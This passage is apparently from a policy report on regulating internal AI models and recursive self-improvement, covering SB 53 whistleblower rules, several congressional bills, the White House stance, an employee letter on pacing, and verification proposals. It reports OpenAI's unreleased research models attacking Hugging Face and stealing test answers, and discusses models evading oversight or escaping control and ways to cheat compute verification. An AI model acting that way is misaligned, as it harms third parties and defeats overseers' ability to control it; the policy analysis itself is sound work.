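Employees may notice a problem in an internal model long before anyone outside the company does. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules. They need reasonable cause for their belief, but don't have to prove the danger is real.

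Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any whom a report accuses.

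If a covered employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. This demanding standard helps employees because a company can often find another reason to dismiss someone.

Most engineers who train models probably don't qualify, since safety incidents are not their responsibility. They can still use California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, to report that their company has broken the law. The table shows how these rules apply to someone worried about automated research.

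| What the employee believes | Employee responsible for safety incidents | Other employee |
|---|---|---|
| The company is breaking its published framework by letting a model do research unsupervised | Protected under SB 53 | Can use the general whistleblower law |
| A research model is evading oversight and could cause a catastrophe, but the company has broken no rule | Protected under SB 53 | Not protected under SB 53 |
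| AI is making research much faster, but the employee cannot identify a specific danger | Not protected under SB 53 | Not protected under SB 53 |

The bottom row describes a likely early warning of an intelligence explosion. An employee might see research speed up threefold and worry that nobody can check it properly, but be unable to say how it would lead to 50 deaths. IFP says SB 53's protections could apply to automated research when an employee reasonably believes that it creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law. That is correct for covered employees, but many of the people who would see the acceleration first are not covered.

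*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility for whistleblower protections and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### The case for a light first step

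SB 53's supporters deliberately chose a modest law. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft called it a "light-touch approach". Companies write their own safety frameworks and can meet the transparency requirement with documents they already publish. Smaller developers are exempt from most of the work. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, argued in a California State Senate press release that it creates a level playing field by making voluntary commitments mandatory. A careful company then has less reason to fear that rivals will gain an advantage by breaking their promises.

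Lawmakers also have a good reason to collect evidence before writing stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and colleagues, describes how they may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 produces information that lawmakers can use in later laws, and it has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

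Even a light duty on internal use changes a company's legal position. Before SB 53, a developer could ignore its own safety policy without breaking any AI law. Now a published framework covers models that the public may never see, and the state can penalise a large developer for not following it. The duty to secure unreleased models is also valuable, because a thief could use a stolen model without the company's safeguards.

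### The case that the laws see too little

The states rely on companies to describe their own risks, and neither law provides for independent checks on these reports. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit trial plans and results before a drug goes on sale. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but the final law requires companies only to describe their approach to using outside assessors.

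An early dispute showed how hard it can be to enforce rules that companies write for themselves. In February 2026, Fortune reported a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disputed the claim. Because the model had been released, outsiders could at least compare it with the published framework. They would have much less information about an internal model.

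California's penalties are also small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold for counting as large. The fine would matter even less to bigger companies, though several violations could add up and a public lawsuit could damage a company's reputation. Europe's maximum is higher, at least 3% of worldwide turnover, but it does little to deter a company if the law may not apply to its internal models.

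Some critics think California should have enacted SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Audits might have exposed weak monitoring beforehand, but nobody can know whether they would have prevented the attack. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

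SB 53 could create the same false confidence if people assume the state is watching internal research closely. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. *Trust but Verify* supports SB 53 but says California still needs better evaluation, fuller information about incidents and a response to possible RSI.

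Bills in Congress would extend some reporting duties nationwide. New York could move sooner, because the RAISE Act lets its new office consider extra reporting requirements to improve safety and transparency. The office could try to use that power to request figures on research automation, the pace of progress, and the gap between the models companies use internally and those they release. Companies might argue in court that such a rule went beyond the law's focus on catastrophic risk, so the office would have to explain how faster research makes a catastrophe more likely.

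## Bills in Congress and the position of the White House

No federal law requires AI companies to report how far they have automated their own research. As of 3 August 2026, the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of selected AI bills, was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. Several pending bills would cover models that companies use only internally. Two would make companies report on those models, one would protect employees who raise concerns about them, and one would ban the most advanced of them. Any of these bills not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce them.

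### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July with two more members from each party. The bill grew out of a broader draft they had published in June, which would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called that draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

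Much of the FRONTIER Act follows the California and New York laws. It has the same training threshold of 10^26 operations and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. A large developer would have to publish a safety framework that covers its decisions about using models internally. It would also have to send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another schedule the department accepts.

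The bill has stricter enforcement than the state laws. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and an outside auditor would check every year whether each company had followed its own framework. Each day of a violation would count separately, so a company that ignored a duty for 90 days could owe up to $90 million.

The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Under state law, losing control of a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury. The bill drops that condition, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and a company could argue that it never lost control of a model it could still switch off. The reports would also be confidential.

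The bill's strongest provisions on internal use apply to "very large" developers, meaning those that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. They would have to hire a licensed outside assessor with the right to see unredacted records and talk to staff. The assessor would report to Commerce and the company at the same time, at least every six months. METR had no such rights at Anthropic, which could refuse its requests and redact its evidence. Under the bill, a company could still redact the public version of a report, but Commerce could read the full text and decide whether the redactions were justified.

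The company would choose and pay its assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient, although Commerce could revoke the assessor's licence. The standard that assessors must apply is also a problem, because a company passes if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk. For a model that speeds up AI research, the company could cite enormous expected benefits to justify an enormous risk.

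The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover any later model trained largely on the restricted model's outputs. This rule suits recursive self-improvement (RSI) because a company could not get around an order by using the restricted model to produce training data for its successor.

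### What the FRONTIER Act would miss

None of these duties depends on how much research a model does or how fast a company is progressing. As under state law, a company whose rate of progress had doubled would have to tell the government only if it considered the change a source of catastrophic risk.

The rules on who must comply also fit internal models poorly. A developer counts as large only if it has earned more than $50 million over three years and spent $1 billion on AI development. A company that raised billions from investors and sold nothing while it automated its research would be exempt from the framework and quarterly summary requirements, though it would still have to report incidents. Commerce could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, even though better training methods let companies build equally capable models with less computation every year.

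The duties would also start slowly, and only the emergency powers would be available from the start. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the first frameworks would be due on 1 March 2028, the month by which OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher. Commerce would have until late August 2027 to write its licensing rules. If it met that deadline and licensed an assessor the same day, very large developers could still wait another year to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until early 2029.

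The bill might temporarily leave companies with fewer duties than they have now. It would stop states from imposing their own requirements on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, the sponsors' summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law among the laws the bill would override. The override would take effect without delay, so state duties could lapse as much as a year before the federal ones begin. Delaying the override until the first federal frameworks are due would fix this.

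The same commentary criticises the sponsors for dropping what it describes as the best-designed part of their June draft, the whistleblower protections. Members of the public, including employees, could send Commerce confidential reports of incidents, but nothing in the bill would stop a company from firing an employee who did so.

### Reporting a model that can do AI research

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the House on 25 June. It is the only one of the reporting bills that mentions automated research. Moran's press release, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, cites AI systems' growing ability to accelerate their own development as one reason for the bill.

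The Commerce Department would decide which models the bill covers. A company would then have seven days to report certain discoveries about a covered model, even if only its staff use it. These include attempts to evade human oversight and evidence that the model can materially accelerate or automate AI research "when unprompted". PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* says that Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. Fines could reach $2 million per violation, again counted daily, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, and the reports would not be made public.

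The bill would give the government a warning that neither the states nor the FRONTIER Act would provide. Because the trigger is an ability, a company would have to report before any harm occurred and could not wait until release. But the bill would reveal much less about the pace of progress. A company might report once that its model could accelerate research, without ever saying whether the speedup was 10% or tenfold.

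The words "when unprompted" could also narrow the trigger until it covers very little. Almost all the research work that AI now does begins with a person's request. Even the system in Jack Clark's forecast, which could build a better version of itself without help, would start once somebody told it to. If any instruction counts as a prompt, a company could automate its entire research process and have nothing to report. If "unprompted" only means that nobody guides each step, the trigger would cover much more, including some work that agents already do. Commerce would have to settle the question in the guidelines that the bill requires it to write in consultation with AI developers.

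### Protecting employees who report a danger

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act could reveal information that companies fail to report. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and Obernolte helped introduce a House version. It would bar companies from punishing workers who report certain dangers or violations of law to federal authorities, Congress or their own managers. A worker who lost a job could complain to the Labor Department, and go to court if the department took too long. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay.

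SB 53 protects only employees whose jobs involve safety incidents, but the federal bill would also protect the engineers who train models. They could report a company's failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Such a danger is easier to show than a risk of 50 deaths, but the bill might still not protect an engineer who noticed only that research was speeding up.

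The bill would work better alongside the FRONTIER Act than alone. It protects people who report violations of federal law, but federal law currently imposes few duties on AI companies in this area. If companies had to follow a published framework, an engineer who saw their company ignore it would have a specific violation to report.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. The bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before developing a model and get its approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call's *AI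 ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, or systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Most people use "superintelligence" to mean something well beyond human ability, so the word "match" makes the second definition surprisingly broad. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

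Some employees of AI companies support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not play such games. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but told Roll Call that he favoured a more measured approach.

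The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would create a federal programme to test advanced AI systems, including any that might modify themselves to escape human control. The programme would also draw up options for oversight in case superintelligence seemed likely. A passage quoted on Congress.wiki lists "potential nationalization" among these options. The Senate had not debated the bill by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

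### What a law would count as recursive self-improvement

Casar has since called for a narrower bill. On 6 November, the day after METR published its estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled, he posted "Ban RSI" on X. In an interview released five days later, he called a "skinny bill" against RSI an important priority for the next Congress and thought it might attract Republican support. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that when asked how a ban would work, Casar pointed to the bill he had already introduced with Sanders.

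That bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. It instead lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, including deploying it internally. According to Reason, the first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Others include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions.

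The table shows how each bill would apply to three kinds of model, assuming that each model is large enough to be covered and that the company uses it only internally.

| Bill | Coding assistant that engineers direct | Model that runs experiments under supervision | Model that trains its successor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | General duties only | General duties only | General duties, plus an incident report if the company loses control of it |
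| AI Incident Reporting Act | No report, because engineers prompt it | Probably no report, unless it starts work that nobody requested | Report, unless a person's instruction to begin counts as a prompt |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Protects an employee who can point to a specific danger or a broken law | The same | The same, though a specific danger should be easier to show |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Illegal if faster coding counts as greatly accelerating research | Probably illegal | Illegal |

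The FRONTIER Act barely distinguishes between the three models. A company that deliberately let a model train its successor would not have lost control of the model, so it would have no incident to report. At the other extreme, the Sanders–Casar ban could criminalize coding assistants.

That depends on what "greatly accelerate" applies to. AI that makes coding ten times faster might speed up a company's overall progress by only 10% to 20%, so a prosecutor could cite the first figure and a defence lawyer the second. This ambiguity could widen the ban, but it could also lead a court to strike it down, because judges can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to tell what it forbids.

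Reason argues that the word "automate" covers today's models because the bill sets no minimum degree of automation. The sponsors supported this reading when they said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill could also be read more narrowly, because a model that automates "the process" of AI research might have to automate all of it, and Anthropic rated none of its work as fully automated in August.

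The sponsors' closest thing to an answer is Casar's statement that the bill would not pause all AI systems. He also spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. His statement may hold for a model that reads X-rays, but it does not help a general-purpose model that can also do AI research. The sponsors' summary says the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could keep a model after removing them. The ability to do AI research would be hard to remove, because a model that is good at programming and mathematics will generally be useful for AI research too. The sponsors could reply that they want to stop today's frontier models, which would be consistent with a pause but less consistent with Casar's reassurance.

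A skinny bill would need to define recursive self-improvement (RSI) so that a company could tell in advance whether it would break the law and an inspector could check afterwards. A definition based on a model's abilities would be hard to apply in advance, since a company often learns what a model can do only after training it. If the definition were based on the pace of progress, an acceleration would show up only after it had begun. METR's 95% interval for Anthropic's speedup ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so courts would have to settle a statistical dispute over whether the company had exceeded a legal limit of twice the old pace. Such a limit could also penalise a company that had sped up only by buying more chips.

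A ban on an activity would be easier to enforce. For example, Congress could forbid a company to start a large training run unless named people had reviewed and approved the design. Companies control whether they start a run, and the approvals and training logs would be evidence of whether they complied. A company could still have an employee approve whatever the model proposed without examining it, so the law would need to define what a review requires.

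Even a well-written ban of this kind would not affect most of the current acceleration. METR found that the speed-up at Anthropic came mostly from people working faster with AI, which the ban would still allow. A ban broad enough to stop that would also cover tools that programmers use every day. Casar might be able to pass the narrow ban, since it outlaws something no company has yet achieved, but the broad one would almost certainly fail because companies already depend on what it would outlaw. The narrow ban could still be valuable, since it is easier to ban a practice before anyone's business relies on it.

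### The position of the White House

President Trump has resisted calls for more government oversight. Cappelletti notes that this puts him at odds with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described its development as a race that the United States is winning against China. Roll Call quotes him as saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", a view on which a domestic ban would let China win.

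Sanders and Casar accept that other countries matter, and their bill would direct the government to seek an international ban, but they object to delaying domestic rules until there is one. Casar also rejects relying on voluntary commitments that reflect each company's tolerance for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry". Sanders urged Trump to discuss limits on AI with Chinese President Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington the week they unveiled the bill.

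Without Congress, a president can order agencies to test AI models but cannot make a company hand over an unreleased model unless an existing law gives the government that power. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about industrial supplies, to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of safety tests. These requirements applied even to unreleased models that only a company's staff could use. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

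The same limits apply to the executive order on testing that Trump's White House issued in mid-2026. If no statute such as the Defense Production Act backs such an order, companies decide whether federal testers see a model before release. The testers would probably come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced AI models. Companies have reasons to cooperate, since the government is a large customer and can warn them about security flaws. But a company could still decline if testing an internal model would be awkward for it.

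The FRONTIER Act would give the government more power over internal models but limit how the president could use it. The act's emergency orders would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but a president who wanted to stop a dangerous research project would have to persuade the Commerce Department's lawyers that catastrophe was close, which might not be possible until an intelligence explosion was well under way.

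### Where the bills stand after the November elections

Neither House reporting bill had left committee as of its latest listing. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the science committee. Moran's bill went to Energy and Commerce in June and had no co-sponsors in early July, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The whistleblower bill, introduced a year and a half ago, has not become law. Cappelletti thought the Sanders–Casar ban was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress whose members had struggled to agree even on milder rules.

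Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Trahan and Casar will then be in the majority, and their party will choose the chairs of the committees that the FRONTIER Act has to pass. Chairs largely decide which bills get a hearing and a vote. According to Transformer's analysis of the results, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, strong AI legislation is now much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so any bill he opposes needs many Republican votes.

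This favours the reporting bills. Two of them have Republican lead sponsors in the House, and a president who wants to beat China could sign a law that mainly collects information. He might also like a single federal rule in place of several state ones. The FRONTIER Act includes such a rule, but that part could now be harder to pass because Democrats from California and New York may not want to override their own states' laws.

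Congress can also investigate without passing a law. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (legal orders to testify or produce documents). Committees can use subpoenas to gather information for possible laws. A company cannot refuse to hand over a document simply because it contains trade secrets, although committees often agree to keep such material confidential.

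The most useful documents already exist, and a committee could demand them. They include the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment, the private version of its August risk report, Google DeepMind's index scores for unreleased models, and each company's records of when staff began using a new model. With these, committee staff could compare progress at the three companies, which no outsider can do now. In a hearing, members could ask Google DeepMind to reconcile its October finding of no significant acceleration with its chief's remarks in November. A witness who knowingly lied to the committee would be committing a crime, unlike an executive who lied to a newspaper.

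Subpoenas are much less useful for continuous monitoring because they produce records only of what a company has already measured. A company that never calculated its acceleration would have no figure to hand over. Few congressional staff could interpret a training log without outside help. If a company refused to comply, the committee's chamber could vote to hold it in contempt, but a criminal case would depend on Trump's Justice Department, and a civil suit could take months or years.

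## The employees' letter on pacing and the case for government to act early

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of competing AI companies asked the US government for help in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development, usually by agreement among companies or states. The employees wanted the government to help create the means to do this, because at present nobody has them. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

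### What the employees asked for

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the full letter, which is only a few sentences long. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control. They say society may need "the option to buy time", but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

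The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 by 2 August. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety all signed. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the letter as companies.

An early count found 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google DeepMind. That is about 10%, 3% and 2% of their employees, based on rough staff numbers from LinkedIn. The concern reaches the top of these companies, but the letter doesn't show that most of their staff share it, or that those who didn't sign disagree. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names, so some employees probably thought signing was risky, and others may not have signed for the same reason.

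In 2023, another open letter called for a six-month pause in frontier development. Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog* notes that Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio signed it. The employees asked for much less, which made it easier for people who still build frontier models to sign.

### What the letter leaves open

The letter doesn't define pacing or specify what speed would be too fast, what would trigger a slowdown, or who would decide. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the letter's language as careful and slightly vague. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted only the ability to pause later, not a pause now.

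The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concludes that the letter's signatories don't agree with each other. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow down to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought even an indefinite ban might become urgent, while another OpenAI employee signed but opposed stopping. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

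Mowshowitz defends the letter's ambiguity, arguing that a blunter one would have attracted fewer signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the ambiguity hides the scale of the danger. He says experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that engineers who disagreed that much about a bridge's safety would close the bridge.

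Soares also points out that the letter's phrase "emerging risks" could mean two very different things. If the signatories are worried about more incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, better monitoring and security might be enough, but if they are worried about a superintelligence that nobody can control, governments would need the power to stop its development. Officials who want to grant the employees' request will have to decide which problem they are trying to solve.

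### Four premises for acting early

The letter contains more assertion than argument. A fuller case for early government involvement needs four premises: AI systems can cause harm before they are released, people outside the companies can see little of what happens inside them, no company can safely slow down alone, and governments may have less warning than they need to build the necessary institutions.

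The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence that a model can cause harm before its release. OpenAI told Nolan's magazine, Fortune, that the unreleased model involved was a research prototype it had never intended to release. A law that applied only at release would never have covered that model. But the harm was modest, and predicting a catastrophe from stolen test answers is an extrapolation. Governments can accept that internal models need security rules and incident reports without accepting that such a model could soon threaten humanity.

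Outsiders can see more than they could a year ago. Companies have published figures on automation, and METR has worked inside Anthropic. Outsiders can also notice the consequences of internal research, as Hugging Face did when it detected the intrusion before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. But they still depend on companies for evidence about causes and speed. IFP gives the example of large-scale reinforcement learning, a major source of recent progress that people outside the companies understand poorly. OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in 2020, and in 2022 Google published detailed results on how models improve with scale. Companies have therefore chosen today's secrecy, and they or lawmakers could reverse part of it.

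If no company can safely slow down alone, AI companies face what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by racing, whatever its rivals do, although all might prefer that nobody raced. It is plausible that no company can safely stop alone for long, but much less plausible that none can stop briefly. Sam Altman said the July attack forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and the company survived. A company with a four-month lead could pause for one month and still be three months ahead.

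No company knows the size of its lead, because its rivals also keep their best models internal. Better information about everyone's progress could therefore make short pauses safer. Companies have a reason to exaggerate this uncertainty, since it gives them an excuse not to pause. Mowshowitz thinks that each company would benefit from moving more resources into safety research even if its rivals did not.

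The last premise concerns time. Under the FRONTIER Act, the first report from an outside assessor might not arrive until early 2029. In the September paper's simplified calculation, progress becomes ten times faster about 17 months after AI takes over all the research. IFP reports that barely 50 people worldwide work on technology for checking how other parties use their chips.

Governments can act faster with powers they already have. Earlier in the summer, according to Nolan, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its abilities. The administration did this with few rules and little transparency. Blocking access to a finished model is also much simpler than deciding how much of its research a company should hand to AI. So governments can act quickly,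 and the premise is right only if it means that they cannot yet act both quickly and well.

These premises justify preparation, but a decision to slow down would need more support, including evidence that the danger is close and that the benefits of delay outweigh the harms.

### Why companies say they need the government to coordinate

If slowing down alone is too risky, companies could slow down together, but US antitrust law makes that difficult. The law generally bars competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. An agreement to postpone stronger models could look like such a limit, because customers would get a weaker product than competition would have given them. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, named antitrust as one of the obstacles.

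In a statement posted on 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws nevertheless urged companies to work together (New York State Assembly, 2026). They said coordinated pacing was likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

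Similar speeches do not prove an agreement, because executives can reach the same opinion separately. But the suit still gives companies a reason to avoid one another, since records of any private meetings to negotiate limits would be far better evidence for the plaintiffs than the executives' public statements.

Congress could remove this risk by exempting certain agreements from antitrust law, or regulators could do so by publishing guidance on which discussions they consider lawful. A binding limit on training would avoid the problem altogether, because companies would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with their rivals.

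Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both positions are reasonable, because any company can test its models, admit auditors and publish its results on its own, but a shared limit on the pace of development requires competitors to agree. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. A broad exemption could let large companies agree on prices or exclude smaller rivals while they discussed safety.

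Legal protection for pacing talks would also need to let courts dismiss cases promptly, since few companies would rely on protection that worked only after years of litigation. IFP supports a similar "safe harbor" for companies that share information about attempts to copy their models through distillation, and it wants courts to dismiss those cases promptly too. The current bill would let a company use the safe harbor only as a defence, probably after both sides had spent a long time exchanging evidence.

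### IFP's "if-then" version of pacing

IFP assessed the letter and proposed a more precise definition of pacing. The government and the companies would decide in advance which kinds of automated research could pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to spreading existing AI more widely or making AI and society safer.

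A threshold could be a rate of improvement, such as a certain gain on difficult benchmarks from one model to the next. It could also be a specific danger. IFP's examples include a model that finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, a model that helps someone make an effective biological weapon on a small budget, and a series of incidents that together cause a set amount of harm. IFP does not propose numbers for these thresholds.

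Suppose a company uses 50% of its chips for automated research on stronger models, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety research. After crossing a threshold, it halves the research share to 25%, and raises the customer share to 60% and the safety share to 15%. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, halving the chips while researchers' productivity stays the same cuts the pace of software progress by about 27%. If automation had already tripled that pace, the pace after the cut would still be about 2.2 times the original. IFP accepts this kind of outcome and says AI could improve much faster than today even under a paced approach.

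The idea of tying a slowdown to test results predates the letter. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier GovAI proposal, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought companies should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. IFP's plan is milder because the company keeps working and can earn money from the chips it moves.

The plan could also appeal to people who disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Those who expect progress to level off can accept a high threshold because they don't expect companies to reach it, and those who expect an explosion get a plan that is ready when it starts.

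IFP says little about what would persuade a company to comply, and a subsidy that works in ordinary times might be worthless to a company that expects its next model to give it a decisive lead. Estimates of acceleration are also so uncertain that a company near a threshold could argue either that it has crossed it or that it hasn't.

The resources might not go where the government wanted, either. When OpenAI cut the chips for its Astra models in August, extra chips for other models offset about 85% of the cut. Some of the customers who got more access to coding models would be rival AI developers, who could use it to speed up their own research.

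### The capacity IFP wants first

Most of IFP's 23 recommendations are about building capacity before anyone needs it. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI, the federal body that tests advanced models, at least $84 million a year and 184 staff. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, has suggested $50–100 million.

The lower limit is small compared with what the companies spend. In August, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers each used agent computation at a rate of about $1.75 million a year, at the prices outside developers pay. At that rate, CAISI's $84 million would cover computation for 48 people, with nothing left for salaries.

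IFP also wants CAISI to place some of its staff inside frontier companies to learn about major research projects, internal uses of models and attitudes to risk. A quarterly report cannot replace this, because staff on site can ask questions, such as why a team has suddenly doubled its use of agents. CAISI would also have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, so warnings would not have to pass through several layers of management.

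CAISI would also sign contracts with the companies, for example to subsidise computing for safety teams. That could make companies more willing to cooperate, but it would give CAISI conflicting roles, because officials who need a company's goodwill for a joint project may hesitate to report that the company has crossed a threshold.

Six of the recommendations concern verification, which lets one party check how another uses its chips without seeing its secrets. IFP wants a public-private consortium to develop several methods. Meters could record a data centre's power use, which tends to have large, coordinated peaks during training and to be steadier when serving customers. Improved chips could securely report what they run. A trusted AI system could inspect confidential records, report only whether the company had kept to the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

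Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of a company's computing jobs to see whether the results match its declarations. If they reran 1% of the jobs, they would have a 95% chance of checking at least one job from a forbidden project that needed 300, but only a 1% chance if the project needed a single job. Random checks therefore work better against large projects, and they work only if inspectors know about every data centre.

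None of these methods is mature, and a company might disguise training as ordinary use. IFP therefore proposes a contest in which teams sign mock agreements, run real AI work on small clusters and win prizes for cheating without getting caught. Within one country, the threat of legal action could already enforce some rules without new technology, so verification matters most between countries that do not trust each other's courts.

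### What the September paper adds

Chan and colleagues go further than IFP by asking policymakers to consider compulsory reporting and direct limits on progress. Companies would report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their models improve, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Researchers need the spending figures to estimate the returns to research and, from those, whether an acceleration could sustain itself. Companies would also report how they oversee AI systems in important research decisions.

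Benchmarks cannot answer that last question. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes further measures because benchmark scores may not reflect how companies use AI. Scores also can't show whether automation is speeding up dangerous capabilities more than safety research, or whether people can still oversee the work.

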